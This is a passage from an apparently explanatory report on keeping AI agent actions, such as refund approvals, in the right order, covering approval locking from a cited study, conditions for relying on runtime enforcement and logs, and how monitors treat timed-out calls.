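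Other clients can also invalidate a check without making a refund. Suppose a manager withdraws approval for Ana's refund after the agent has read the approval but before the money goes out. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, point out that a serializable database can't prevent this if the approval is stored elsewhere. They propose protecting everything the decision relied on until the effect is final, for example by locking the approval. Their prototype prevented every error they injected in a suite of 28 test histories and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. However, the method works only if the other systems cooperate, because a lock in the agent's runtime can't stop a manager who uses a different program.

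### When enforcement is enough

For a rule that requires one event before another, a company can rely on enforcement and an ordinary log if these conditions hold:

- both events pass through the runtime, and no other client can cause an event that would change the verdict;
- the runtime waits for the earlier effect before starting the later one, or the later call depends on a result that only the earlier one can produce;
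- the log records the enforced order, including when held calls actually run;
- the rule concerns the effects the runtime controls, not temporary states it has removed from the serial order or what a recipient sees.

A single wait can meet these conditions for Rule 1. Meeting them for Rule 3 requires either control over every way of issuing a refund or a complete record from the payment service.

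A call that times out may still take effect, so the runtime has to stop or find out what happened before it continues. If it continues anyway, the monitor should leave the order undetermined. Rules also have to allow for unordered events when the company deliberately runs calls in parallel, when other clients can act between calls, or when the company is checking old logs from a runtime that didn't enforce an order.
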